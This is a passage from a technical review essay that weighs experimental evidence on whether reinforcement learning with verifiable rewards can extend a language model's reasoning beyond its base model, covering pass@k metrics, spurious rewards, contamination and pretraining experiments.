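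Their results support the ordering claim more clearly. After the first stage of the same training recipe, the trillion-parameter model scored 84.2 per cent on the 2026 AIME and the 104-billion-parameter model scored 65.3 per cent. Further rounds of training, including on its own shortest correct solutions, raised the larger model's score to 92.5 per cent. So a developer with a strong base model can reach high scores without training it on a teacher model's solutions.

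### Right answers with wrong reasoning

A base model may also catch up by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right answer to about 64 per cent of problems within 1,024 attempts, and to nearly all of them within 8,192. Models don't guess evenly across that range, but the calculation suggests that AIME scores over thousands of attempts are weak evidence of reasoning ability. This weakens a result in Wu's study, in which ProRL's starting model beat ProRL version 1 on AIME 2024 by 93.3 to 83.3 per cent at 8,192 attempts. With that many attempts, a model that gives more varied answers has an advantage, whether or not it reasons better.

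To check whether the base model was reaching correct answers by guessing, Yue and colleagues removed 12 of the 30 AIME problems because it could occasionally answer them without any reasoning, and the curves for the remaining 18 looked much the same. They also read the correct answers to the hardest of these problems. The base model had at least one valid line of reasoning on five of the six problems they could judge, and the tuned model on four of six. The base models also caught up with the tuned models on coding, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

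It isn't always obvious what counts as valid reasoning, though. One of the base model's answers that Yue and colleagues print as correct is to a problem about what the residents of a town own. The model adds four numbers and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel out, and it reaches the right answer, 73. The method is sound, so the answer isn't a guess, but a strict marker would not accept the working.

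Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) It uses the same formula as pass@k, but counts an answer as correct only if the reasoning is also correct. If d of n answers pass both checks, the score for a problem is:

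CoT-Pass@k = 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k)

People could not read all the answers, so an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged each one several times. The researchers reported results under three rules, which required at least one, a majority or all of the verdicts on an answer to be favourable.

The comparison was between Qwen2.5 32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version tuned with RLVR. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. On CoT-Pass@k, the tuned model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended. On MATH-500 and AMC 2023, another school competition, the benefit was less clear because the base model soon found valid solutions too. On Minerva, the tuned model showed no improvement.

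Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for the answer alone could improve the reasoning. If valid reasoning leads to a right answer 90 per cent of the time, faulty reasoning does so 10 per cent of the time, and 20 per cent of attempts are valid, the average reward is 0.26. In a large group, GRPO then gives valid attempts an average advantage of about +1.46 and faulty ones about −0.36, so valid reasoning becomes more common. They assume that valid reasoning succeeds more often than faulty reasoning and that each group contains both right and wrong answers, so their proof doesn't cover problems on which the model always fails.

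The incentive is also imperfect, because a faulty solution with a right answer still earns full reward. When the researchers repeated the tuning themselves, correct reasoning became more common from the first few steps. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those answers still contained flawed reasoning.

The judge is the main weakness of the experiment, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes contradicts itself. Accepting faulty reasoning would probably help the base model, which produces more of it, so this error is unlikely to explain the tuned model's lead. Rejecting valid but untidy working could explain part of the lead, because base models' answers are often badly formatted. The researchers read a selection of the judge's verdicts on difficult problems and found them reliable. The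 study is also limited to one pair of models and to mathematics.

With those reservations, the AIME results count against a strong version of the ceiling claim. At 1,024 attempts, the tuned model alone gave a valid solution on more problems than the base model alone did. The earlier finding that the base had valid reasoning on most hard problems doesn't directly contradict this, since it came from a smaller model with a different tuned version.

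### What a teacher's solutions add

Distillation avoids the zero-signal problem because the student doesn't have to find the first correct solution. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math 7B with a version trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning. The distilled model scored well above the base model at every k they tested, but a version tuned with RLVR did not. They conclude that distillation can add reasoning the base model lacked.

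Different teams had trained those models on different data, so the training method is not the only possible explanation. Wu and colleagues made a more controlled comparison, using the same base model and the same set of problems for both methods. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions maintained or increased the number of problems solved within 256 attempts on all six mathematics tests, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. On Minerva, reinforcement learning led by 41 to 36 per cent at the first attempt, but fine-tuning led by 67 to 55 per cent at 256 attempts.

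Cai and colleagues combined the two methods in boundary-aware curriculum RL. They first had the model attempt each training problem 256 times to find those it solved rarely or never. A stronger model then wrote worked solutions to between 20 and 43 problems near the boundary of what the model could solve, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on these solutions. Finally, they ran ordinary GRPO on problems hard enough to be useful but not so hard that every answer would fail. They ran these steps three times, so each model was trained on about 60 to 100 teacher solutions.

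They tried the method on five starting models, most of which had already had some post-training. The average changes in pass@256 across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, in percentage points, were:

| Starting model | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum with teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | −5.0 | +10.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | +1.2 | +8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | +14.1 | +17.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | −15.0 | +7.0 |
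| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | +2.0 | +5.8 |
| Average | −0.5 | +9.8 |

Ordinary RLVR raised Qwen3's score by 14 points and lowered Llama's by 15, so its average gain is a poor guide to what a developer should expect from any particular model. The curriculum's gains are more consistent, but their size is uncertain because a more detailed table in the same paper lists three of the curriculum's AIME scores as 10 points lower. With those figures, the average gain would be about 7.8 points.

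The starting scores are a more serious concern. The DeepSeek model in the last row solved only 16.7 per cent of AIME 2024 problems within 256 attempts, although Wen's team relied on it to judge other models' mathematics. Wu's team recorded 83.3 per cent for an older DeepSeek model less than a fifth of its size. Cai's test setup may have cut off long answers or failed to parse some of them. If so, part of the improvement could come from shorter or better-formatted answers, and the same doubt applies to ordinary RLVR's large gain on Qwen3.

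The experiment also has no version that uses the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning, and none that uses the curriculum without a teacher, so we can't tell which part of the method produced the result. If the teacher did, the result is compatible with a ceiling on RLVR alone, and suggests that a small number of outside solutions can raise it.

### Why a ceiling can leave room for progress

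The evidence fits a loose version of the ceiling claim fairly well. In mathematics, RLVR mostly makes a model reliable on problems that the starting model could solve occasionally, and it adds a few others. The strict version, that RLVR never makes a new problem solvable, looks doubtful given ProRL's lasting gains on puzzles and the results for valid reasoning on AIME. How well the claim holds depends on whether "in some form" means one success in a hundred attempts or one in ten thousand.

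Even the loose version has little bearing on practical progress. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time needs about 230 attempts to have a 90 per cent chance of producing a right answer, and someone still has to identify it. Researchers can, because they have the answer key. A programmer with good tests might too, but most users could not, and taking the most common answer would probably select a mistake. Raising the success rate from 1 to 90 per cent therefore turns an ability that hardly anyone could use into a useful one.

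It also leaves tuned models considerable room to improve without a new base. In the comparison of six algorithms, the base solved 69 per cent of the new problems within 256 attempts, while the best tuned model solved 28 per cent at the first attempt. Lucky answers inflate this 41-point gap, and nobody has shown that training can close it. Yue and colleagues tripled the length of their GRPO run and gained only 3 more points on new problems.

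## The same reinforcement learning applied to Qwen and Llama

Ordinary RLVR helped Qwen3 and harmed Llama in Cai's experiments. The difference may not come from their base models, because most of the starting models had already received some post-training. Other researchers have given untuned Qwen and Llama bases the same reinforcement learning, and some then altered the Llama base to find out what it lacked.

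### Four habits in a number game

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5 3B with Llama 3.2 3B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game requires search and planning but little mathematical knowledge, so a model can't win just by having read more mathematics.

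Both models began with similarly low scores. The researchers trained each for 250 steps with PPO, one of the algorithms in Yue's comparison, and sampled four answers per problem. Qwen reached about 60 per cent and Llama about 30 per cent. Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate from around step 30, when it began to check its work and switch approaches.

To explain the difference, Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini look for four habits in the models' answers:

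- verification, or checking an intermediate result
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that isn't working
- subgoal setting, or breaking the problem into steps
- backward chaining, or working back from the target

Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four habits far more often than Llama 3.2 3B. Even Llama 3.1 70B, which has over 20 times as many parameters, rarely backtracked. Reinforcement learning can't strengthen a habit that never appears in a model's outputs, just as it can't reinforce correct answers the model never produces.

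Two models can differ in many ways, so the researchers also changed Llama's habits and repeated the reinforcement learning. They first fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to display particular habits, a step they call priming.

| What Llama trained on before reinforcement learning | Result afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | About 30% |
| Solutions that include backtracking | Similar to Qwen or better |
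| Solutions with all four habits but wrong answers | Same as with correct solutions |
| Empty reasoning, or placeholder text of matching length | About 30–35% |

The placeholder result rules out longer answers as the explanation. The more surprising result, with wrong answers, suggests that Llama needed examples of how to search rather than solutions to copy. Priming is still a form of distillation, since the examples came from a much stronger model.

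Priming on Countdown might only help with Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried altering the pretraining data. They used Qwen2.5 32B to find mathematical web pages that contained the four habits and to rewrite each as a question, some reasoning and an answer. They made a control set in the same way from pages that showed few of the habits. After continued pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the first set, Llama improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning, while the Llama trained on the control set improved only a little.

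That is less than a ten-thousandth of the text in one of Olmo 3's 100-billion-token mid-training runs. Because Qwen rewrote both sets, Llama's gain can't come just from training on a Qwen model's prose. But pages on which people check and revise their work may also contain better mathematics, and the experiment tested only Countdown. It shows that a small gap in a base model's behavior can hold back reinforcement learning on one task, but not that 8.3 million tokens would make Llama as good as Qwen at mathematics in general.

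### Rewards that have nothing to do with the right answer

A base model that already has useful habits may need little guidance to use them. To test how little is enough, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and replaced the usual reward with progressively worse ones. The model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500 before training.

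| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 | +15.3 |
| The model's own most common answer out of 64 | +27.1 | – |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| Nothing: each response had a 50% chance of a reward | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 | +10.3 |

For the third row, the researchers selected problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and rewarded it for repeating that answer. They suspect this works because many wrong answers are close to correct, so the reasoning behind them is mostly sound. The random reward can't work that way, because it contains no information about the answer.

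Shao and colleagues then applied the same rewards to eight other models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except, in some cases, the random one. The OLMo 2 models improved substantially only when correct answers earned the reward. Spurious rewards almost never helped Llama or OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. The training method and data were the same, so whether the training worked depended on the base model.

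Part of the reason is that Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python code when solving problems, although it can't run the code. Before training, 65 per cent of its MATH-500 answers contained code. It was right 61 per cent of the time when it used code and about 28 per cent when it didn't. (A table in the paper gives 35 per cent for the second figure, but only 28 fits the overall score of 49.4.) Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code above 95 per cent.

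Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent without any training. The same sentence lowered the score of the general-purpose Qwen2.5 7B from 41.6 to 22.2 per cent and that of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent. Qwen2.5 7B also writes a lot of code, but it does better without it, and almost all of its gain from reinforcement learning came from problems on which it stopped using code. Training seems to have made each Qwen model rely more on whichever of its existing methods worked better.

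Code explains only part of the improvement. When the researchers withheld rewards from any answer that contained Python, rewarding the boxed format no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math, but rewarding correct answers still did. When correct answers were rewarded without that restriction, the model used more code at first, then less as it got better at reasoning in words. That looks more like learning than switching between methods it already had.

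### How random rewards can favour common habits

A random reward ought to achieve nothing on average, because it pushes every answer up as often as down. Shao and colleagues trace its effect to a safety limit in GRPO called clipping. Let r be a token's new probability divided by its old one, and A the advantage of the answer that contains it. The update maximises

min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

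where the clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Once a rewarded token's probability has risen by the fraction ε, or a penalised token's has fallen by that fraction, the update stops pushing it further.

Suppose ε is 0.2. A token with a probability of 0.01 stops rising at 0.012 and stops falling at 0.008, so the two limits are balanced. A token with a probability of 0.9 stops falling at 0.72, but its upper limit would be 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1. Lucky rewards can therefore keep raising the common token's probability, while unlucky ones can lower it only to 0.72. Over many updates, this makes the model do more of what it already tended to do.

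For Qwen2.5-Math, that means writing code, which happens to help. When the researchers removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance over 650 steps, and performance in separate runs rose or fell by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly concludes that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how evenly the model spreads probability over tokens, rather than extracting information from the reward.

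### Whether Qwen was reasoning or remembering

Some of the gain from random rewards is an artefact of a low starting score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same team, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math 7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, only two points less than the gain from random rewards. The paper describes one such prompt as placeholder text of the kind designers use to fill a page. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object to such claims of improvement because a model that has supposedly learned to reason better should at least beat the score its base model gets with a good prompt, which requires no further training.

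*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that data contamination makes such results unreliable. If Qwen's pretraining data included the test questions with their answers, reinforcement learning might only make the model recall those answers more often. The study considers similar spurious rewards, including an inverted one given only for wrong answers.

To distinguish recall from reasoning, Shao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math on AIME 2025, whose questions were written after its pretraining ended. Rewards that didn't depend on correct answers changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, while rewarding correct answers worked clearly better. Most of the benefit that these spurious rewards had brought on AIME 2024 was gone, as we would expect if the model remembered the older questions. The evidence is thin, though, because a gain of 4.5 points on AIME is only one or two problems.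 The 2025 problems may also have been harder for the model.

Qwen2.5-Math remained accurate when the researchers changed the numbers in familiar questions, which suggests that it hadn't simply memorised the answers. But when they retold a question with a different story, it stopped using code. It may have learned to recognise a type of question and apply a stored method. In one example it wrote √117 as 10.816653826391969, which is correct to 14 decimal places, without running any code. Shao and colleagues conjecture that the model saw many solutions with code and printed results during pretraining.

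*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers inside the model that it links to a switch from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. It treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. But the model could have got some of those questions right because it used code more often or repeated itself less, so this selection partly assumes what the study sets out to explain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* trains on datasets that are not among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, which makes leakage of the training problems less likely, but the test questions could still have leaked.

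Contamination and useful habits could both have contributed, and nobody outside Alibaba can check the pretraining data. Either way, a model can't learn mathematics from random rewards, so whatever raised the score must have been in the base model already. The result is therefore good evidence for elicitation, the view defended by Lambert, who also worked on *Spurious Rewards*. It's much weaker evidence about reinforcement learning with correct rewards, which did better on new questions.

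The dispute also affects the evidence on the ceiling claim, because Yue's comparison of six algorithms and several other pass@k experiments used Qwen2.5 models. If a base model has memorized some answers, it will eventually produce them when researchers sample hundreds of times, and its reasoning will seem broader than it is. Contamination would then make reinforcement learning appear to add less than it does. Shao and colleagues recommend confirming RLVR results on other model families, which is still good advice when most new open models derive from Qwen.

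### Making Llama respond by changing its mid-training

Gandhi's experiment altered Llama's base model slightly for one game. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to make the base model suitable for reinforcement learning in mathematics generally. They first applied GRPO to the same two models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, using about 8,000 problems and 16 answers per problem.

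Qwen improved on every test tracked, and its answers gradually lengthened. Llama gained little and got worse on GSM8K. It typically gave a boxed answer immediately and then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit, so those answers contained no reasoning for the reward to strengthen.

Wang and colleagues then mid-trained copies of Llama on 20 billion tokens of mathematical web text, using a different dataset for each copy, and repeated the reinforcement learning. The copy trained on MegaMath-Web-Pro, a set of web pages cleaned up by a language model, made large gains. The copy trained on FineMath-4plus, another well-known dataset, made only marginal gains and still fell into repetition. The two copies had differed only slightly before reinforcement learning.

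Adding short worked solutions helped only when the mix also contained a little instruction data, while adding long ones raised scores but made training unstable. Here too, the researchers had to adjust the recipe to suit the base model. They prevented collapse by changing the prompt and raising the length limit in stages, from 2,048 tokens to 8,192.

The final version went through 200 billion tokens, nearly three quarters of them from a larger set of cleaned-up mathematical pages. Wang and colleagues then made three branches, each with 20 billion more tokens, of which 30 per cent were questions with solutions. The solutions were long in one branch, short in another and mixed in the third. The base models scored as follows before reinforcement learning:

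| | Original Llama 3.2 3B | After 200B tokens | Long branch | Mixed branch | Short branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 30.5 | 56.0 | 56.1 | 64.4 | 63.3 |
| MATH-500 | 7.4 | 22.4 | 25.8 | 30.8 | 31.4 |
| Average of four main tests | 10.6 | 21.7 | 23.5 | 27.3 | 25.5 |

After reinforcement learning, the long branch performed about as well as Qwen2.5 3B, and the other two were slightly behind. This is strong evidence that the original difference between the families came from their training data rather than anything fixed in Llama's design. The long branch also benefited from training on reasoning distilled from stronger models. The researchers aim to do without such distillation in future work.

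The result only partly supports a simple version of the stall claim. OctoThinker shows that improving the tuned models required a better base, since a mid-trained model counts as a new base. But the developers did not have to pretrain that base from scratch. They took one that another company had released and trained it on 220 billion more tokens, about 4 per cent of the number used in Olmo 3 32B's main pretraining run.

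### When the better-scoring base is the worse one to tune

Wang's results show that a base model's test scores can be a poor guide to how well it will perform after reinforcement learning. Among the 3-billion-parameter models, the long branch had the lowest average of the three before reinforcement learning and the best results after it. Among the 1-billion-parameter models, it ended slightly behind. In another run, the team compared copies of Llama after 70 billion and 100 billion tokens of mid-training. The two scored about the same before reinforcement learning, but the one with more mid-training did better afterward.

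In these cases, more training helped in a way that the base scores didn't show, but it can also do harm that they don't show. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 1B saved at different points in its pretraining. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After tuning on a popular set of assistant conversations, however, the 3-trillion-token version did worse than the 2.3-trillion-token version, by up to 3 per cent on a test of instruction following and about 2 per cent on standard benchmarks. It did only as well as a model pretrained on half as much text.

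Springer and colleagues think longer pretraining makes a model's weights more sensitive to change. They tested this by adding random noise to the weights of small models they had pretrained. The same noise did more damage to models pretrained for longer. At first, the benefit of extra pretraining outweighs this fragility, but eventually the damage from tuning grows faster than the base improves. Using smaller updates during tuning reduces the damage, although the model then learns less of the new task.

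This contradicts the ordering claim if "better" means a higher base score or more pretraining compute at the same size. But the effect may be confined to extreme cases. At 3 trillion tokens, OLMo 1B had seen about 3,000 tokens per parameter. The researchers found no such effect in OLMo 7B at up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. Llama 3 8B, at nearly 1,900, is closer to the range where the effect began, but nobody knows whether the effect depends on this ratio.

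The saved versions of OLMo also came from points in pretraining with different learning rates, which scale the size of each update, and this could explain part of the result. Springer and colleagues removed this difference, but only in models of their own with at most 90 million parameters. They did not test reinforcement learning, so their finding doesn't explain why Llama responded poorly to it.

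*DAiSy* (Fan and Jaggi, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from choosing pretraining text better instead of adding more. During training, a small auxiliary model scores candidate documents by how much they are likely to help on a chosen target, here a sample of educational web pages. The language model then trains only on the highest-scoring documents. Fan and Jaggi pretrained 720-million-parameter models on 33.6 billion tokens each, with and without this selection, then instruction-tuned them on the same data for one to five passes.

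When Fan and Jaggi asked questions in chat format, the models trained on selected text averaged 2.0 to 4.8 points higher across seven reasoning tests than the model trained on random text after every pass of tuning. With plain questions, tuning sharply lowered every model's accuracy. One model, whose text selection kept about one candidate token in 16, led by 5.0 points before tuning and still led by 3.9 after five passes, so most of a pretraining gain can survive quite a lot of tuning.

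Random web text is a fairly weak comparison. A model pretrained on an ordinary filtered set of educational pages reached a best chat average of 50.4 per cent, against 46.6 for random text. The two most selective versions of Fan and Jaggi's method reached 50.8 and 51.2. Ordinary filtering therefore gave most of the lasting benefit, and the method's further gain of less than a point is hard to trust because the researchers trained each model only once.

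The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Springer's team varied the length of training, while Fan and Jaggi kept it constant and varied the data. Fan and Jaggi trained their models on about 47 tokens per parameter, far below the point where Springer's team found any harm. Using better data for the same length of training seems a safer way to improve a small base model than adding more data.

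Fan and Jaggi's gains of several points on reasoning tests were a poor predictor of how well the models would learn to follow instructions. On IFEval, the best score after tuning was 35.9 per cent for the model trained on random text and between 36.8 and 37.3 per cent for those trained on selected text.

Ordinary benchmarks mostly measure whether a model's answers are right. Reinforcement learning also depends on whether the base model sometimes checks its work, can write at length without repeating itself, and was trained on solutions similar to those it will need. Supervised tuning depends on how much the weights can change without the model losing what it has already learned. A base model without these properties can score as well on benchmarks as one that has them.

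Researchers can still detect these properties by counting habits in a base model's answers, as Gandhi's team did, or by putting each candidate through a short run of the intended post-training. The second method is more reliable but makes the ordering claim almost circular, since a "better" base then just means one that did better after tuning. If bases are ranked by their scores alone, the claim holds often enough to be useful when the differences are large, and is least reliable when the scores are within a few points of each other.

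## Experiments that control what was in pretraining

Experiments on public base models alone can't settle the ceiling claim, because the models' pretraining data are mostly undisclosed. If a tuned model solves a problem that its base model failed a thousand times, reinforcement learning may have created a new ability, or strengthened a method that the base model had learned from a handful of documents. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues argue in *Echo Chamber* (2025) that this uncertainty has led to false conclusions about what tuning does.

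Besides pretraining small models on known data, researchers can teach a model artificial skills that it can't have met before.

### A word problem with every step known

Zhang and colleagues generated arithmetic problems for their 100-million-parameter models with a program that first creates a network of quantities, each calculated from others by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The number of operations sets the difficulty. The program then chooses numbers and turns the network into a story about zoos, schools or film festivals. Because the same network can be used for any of these settings, the researchers can vary difficulty and context separately.

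One of the school problems asks how many public high schools Evervale City has. In simplified form, it gives these facts:

- Westhaven City has 3 public high schools, the same number of elementary schools, and 2 medical schools.
- Brightford has as many medical schools as Westhaven has schools of all kinds.
- Evervale has twice as many medical schools as Brightford.
- Evervale's elementary schools equal its own high schools plus Westhaven's medical schools.
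- Evervale has 22 schools in total.

Westhaven has 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 schools, so Brightford has 8 medical schools and Evervale has 16 medical schools. If Evervale has x high schools, it has x + 2 elementary schools. Then x + (x + 2) + 16 = 22, so x is 2. The problem also includes the numbers of elementary and high schools in Brightford, which the solution doesn't use. It leaves out the fact that a city's total is the sum of its three kinds of school, so the model must have learned this already.

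A program checks the reasoning steps as well as the final answer. Each quantity must have the right value and be derived from the right quantities. A model that miscounted Westhaven's schools but still answered 2 would get no credit, so lucky answers can't inflate pass@k as they might on AIME.

### When reinforcement learning went beyond pretraining

Zhang and colleagues pretrained a base model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts at each problem, the model could solve almost all problems of this kind, some problems with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. They then trained copies of this model with GRPO, each on about 200,000 problems from a different range of difficulty.

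On problems with 2 to 10 operations, first-attempt accuracy rose but pass@128 did not, whichever range the training used. On harder problems, the result depended on the training range. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Rewards barely rose when training used easier problems (7 to 10 operations) or much harder ones (17 to 20). The zero-advantage argument predicts the result of the run on 17 to 20 operations.

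These gains are hard to explain as occasional successes becoming more frequent. A base model with a pass@128 of 1 per cent on a set of equally hard problems solves each one about once in 12,700 attempts. However, the base model could already perform every operation and chain up to ten of them, and reinforcement learning trained it to build longer chains. Whether this refutes the ceiling claim depends on whether being able to perform each step counts as having the ability "in some form".

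The researchers also kept the reinforcement learning fixed and varied the share of hard problems in pretraining. More hard problems produced better base models and better tuned models, consistent with the ordering claim. But reinforcement learning helped most when about a fifth of the pretraining problems were hard, adding more than 22 points to pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Larger shares left less room for it to improve the model.

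### How much exposure a new context needs

To study transfer between contexts, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on zoo problems of every length and on a small share of school problems with only two operations. They then applied reinforcement learning to an equal mix of zoo and school problems with 2 to 20 operations.

When school problems made up 0 or 0.1 per cent of pretraining, the model did not learn to solve longer ones. With 1 per cent, it learned to solve even those with 20 operations. Its pretraining included no long school problems, but it could already solve long zoo problems and had been trained on a little school vocabulary.

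The range of problem lengths in pretraining matters as well as the amount of exposure. In another experiment, school problems made up just 0.1 per cent of pretraining but covered the full range of lengths, and models transferred well to school problems even when reinforcement learning used only zoo problems. When pretraining instead contained the two-operation examples at 1 per cent, reinforcement learning had to include school problems too. Performance improved little when school problems made up 1 per cent or less of the reinforcement learning data, but pass@128 rose by more than 76 points when they made up 10 per cent.

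So a base model that lacks an ability can still be a good starting point for learning it, if the model has already learned the component skills in some context. It needs far less training in the new context than in the underlying reasoning.

### Splitting a fixed budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning

A developer with a fixed budget can spend it on improving the base through mid-training or on reinforcement learning. To compare the two, Zhang and colleagues converted the cost of reinforcement learning into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens:

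equivalent tokens = 5/3 × problems × answers per problem × tokens per answer, including the question

Ordinary training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Reinforcement learning takes about ten: two to generate the token, two to compare it with a reference copy of the model, and six to update the weights. Reinforcement learning therefore uses about 5/3 as much compute per token. A run of 100 steps, each with 1,024 problems and six answers of 2,048 tokens per problem, uses as much compute as mid-training on about 2.1 billion tokens.

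The researchers gave reinforcement learning 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100 per cent of the budget and mid-training the rest. Both stages used mostly problems with 11 to 14 operations. On problems of that length, a 20 per cent share for reinforcement learning gave the best first-attempt accuracy. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, which neither stage had included, an 80 per cent share did best. They report that mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 per cent on these hardest problems.

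That advantage depends on the budget and the measure. At 8.4 billion tokens and above, reinforcement learning alone had the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems, although the 80 per cent share still did best on the first attempt. With many attempts, enough reinforcement learning could evidently make up for the missing mid-training. But 8.4 billion tokens is nearly as much as the model's whole pretraining, and the Olmo team used far less reinforcement learning relative to pretraining.

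Mid-training also provides correct solutions to problems with 11 to 14 operations, while reinforcement learning only provides feedback on whether the model's own answers are right. Part of the 10.8 per cent may therefore come from training on these solutions, which developers don't have for problems nobody has solved.

### Learning to combine known skills

The arithmetic results suggest that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine familiar steps to do something the base model could not. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using artificial functions that transform strings of letters. As an invented example, suppose f reverses a string and g doubles every letter. Then f("cat") is "tac", and g(f("cat")) is "ttaacc".

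Yuan and colleagues first taught a model the separate functions through next-token training, then applied reinforcement learning. In their online account, they explain that reinforcement learning on single functions made the model better at those functions but did not teach it to combine them. It learned to do so when reinforcement learning used simple combinations, and it could then handle unseen combinations and longer chains than any in its training. This ability carried over to a different task as long as the model already knew that task's separate skills. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these gains.

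This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a general skill of combining parts, although the base model needs to have learned the parts first. Results from other experiments differ on how much else it needs. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had practised each part of a problem separately learned nothing from reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts, unless supervised fine-tuning had included some two-part examples.

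The difficulty of the training problems may explain the disagreement. Yuan's team began reinforcement learning with simple combinations, which a model may sometimes get right by chance or by roughly guessing the method. A chain of three to five parts has many more places to go wrong, so the model may need two-part examples to get its first correct answers.

Training on separate skills seems to be a poor substitute for training on tasks that combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models reached good accuracy on individual mathematical skills after reinforcement learning but usually failed when a problem needed two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

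Combining learned skills also has limits. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned to write programs that simulate moving objects. After training on six features separately, such as gravity or a moving box, it could combine them, but it solved almost none of the problems with qualitatively different kinds of motion. *OMEGA* likewise reports accuracy near zero in most settings that call for a new strategy. Combining skills worked better in *RL Grokking Recipe* than in *OMEGA*, perhaps because a programmer can often join two pieces of code without a new idea.

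### One pretraining format that crowds out the rest

Reinforcement learning can narrow what a model does when the training problems are already familiar. Zhao and colleagues pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical web pages, code and different mixtures of solved problems. The solved problems came from three public collections with recognisable formats. TinyGSM has solutions written as short Python programs, OpenMathInstruct1 has code in another style, and OpenMathInstruct2 has solutions in ordinary language.

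After pretraining on all three, the 150-million-parameter model answered in a mixture of formats. The researchers then trained it with PPO on GSM8K's school math problems. Within one pass through the questions, it was writing almost nothing but TinyGSM-style programs, and accuracy rose most over the same period. By the end of training, pass@64 had fallen slightly. A stronger penalty for drifting from the base model preserved some answers in ordinary language and kept pass@64 stable, with similar first-attempt accuracy, so some of the narrowing was avoidable.

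The model didn't always settle on the best format. In one experiment, 62 per cent of the base model's answers followed the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28 per cent followed TinyGSM, but during training the model soon shifted to TinyGSM, whose answers were more accurate. The researchers then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining. The new base model began with a similar mixture of answers, and its TinyGSM answers were still more accurate. This time, however, the model switched to OpenMathInstruct1 during training, and overall accuracy fell. A developer could not have predicted this from the base model's scores or its usual answers.

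Format was not the whole story, because a model pretrained only on TinyGSM also improved. Practice on GSM8K also helped the 1-billion-parameter models with MATH-500, a harder test that reinforcement learning had not used. First-attempt accuracy for four of the pretraining mixtures was:

| Solved problems in pretraining | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 4.8% | 9.6% |
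| TinyGSM and four passes of OpenMathInstruct1 | 8.6% | 12.6% |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4% | 43.6% |
| All three | 33.4% | 43.8% |

This is a clean test of the ordering claim because the researchers knew what was in the pretraining data and tuned the models the same way. The better bases stayed ahead after tuning and also gained more from it. Adding OpenMathInstruct2 to TinyGSM in the pretraining data raised the untuned model's score by nearly 29 points, several times what reinforcement learning added to the weaker base. Much of that advantage came from a teacher model, Llama 3.1 405B, which wrote OpenMathInstruct2's solutions and based many of the problems on MATH's training set.

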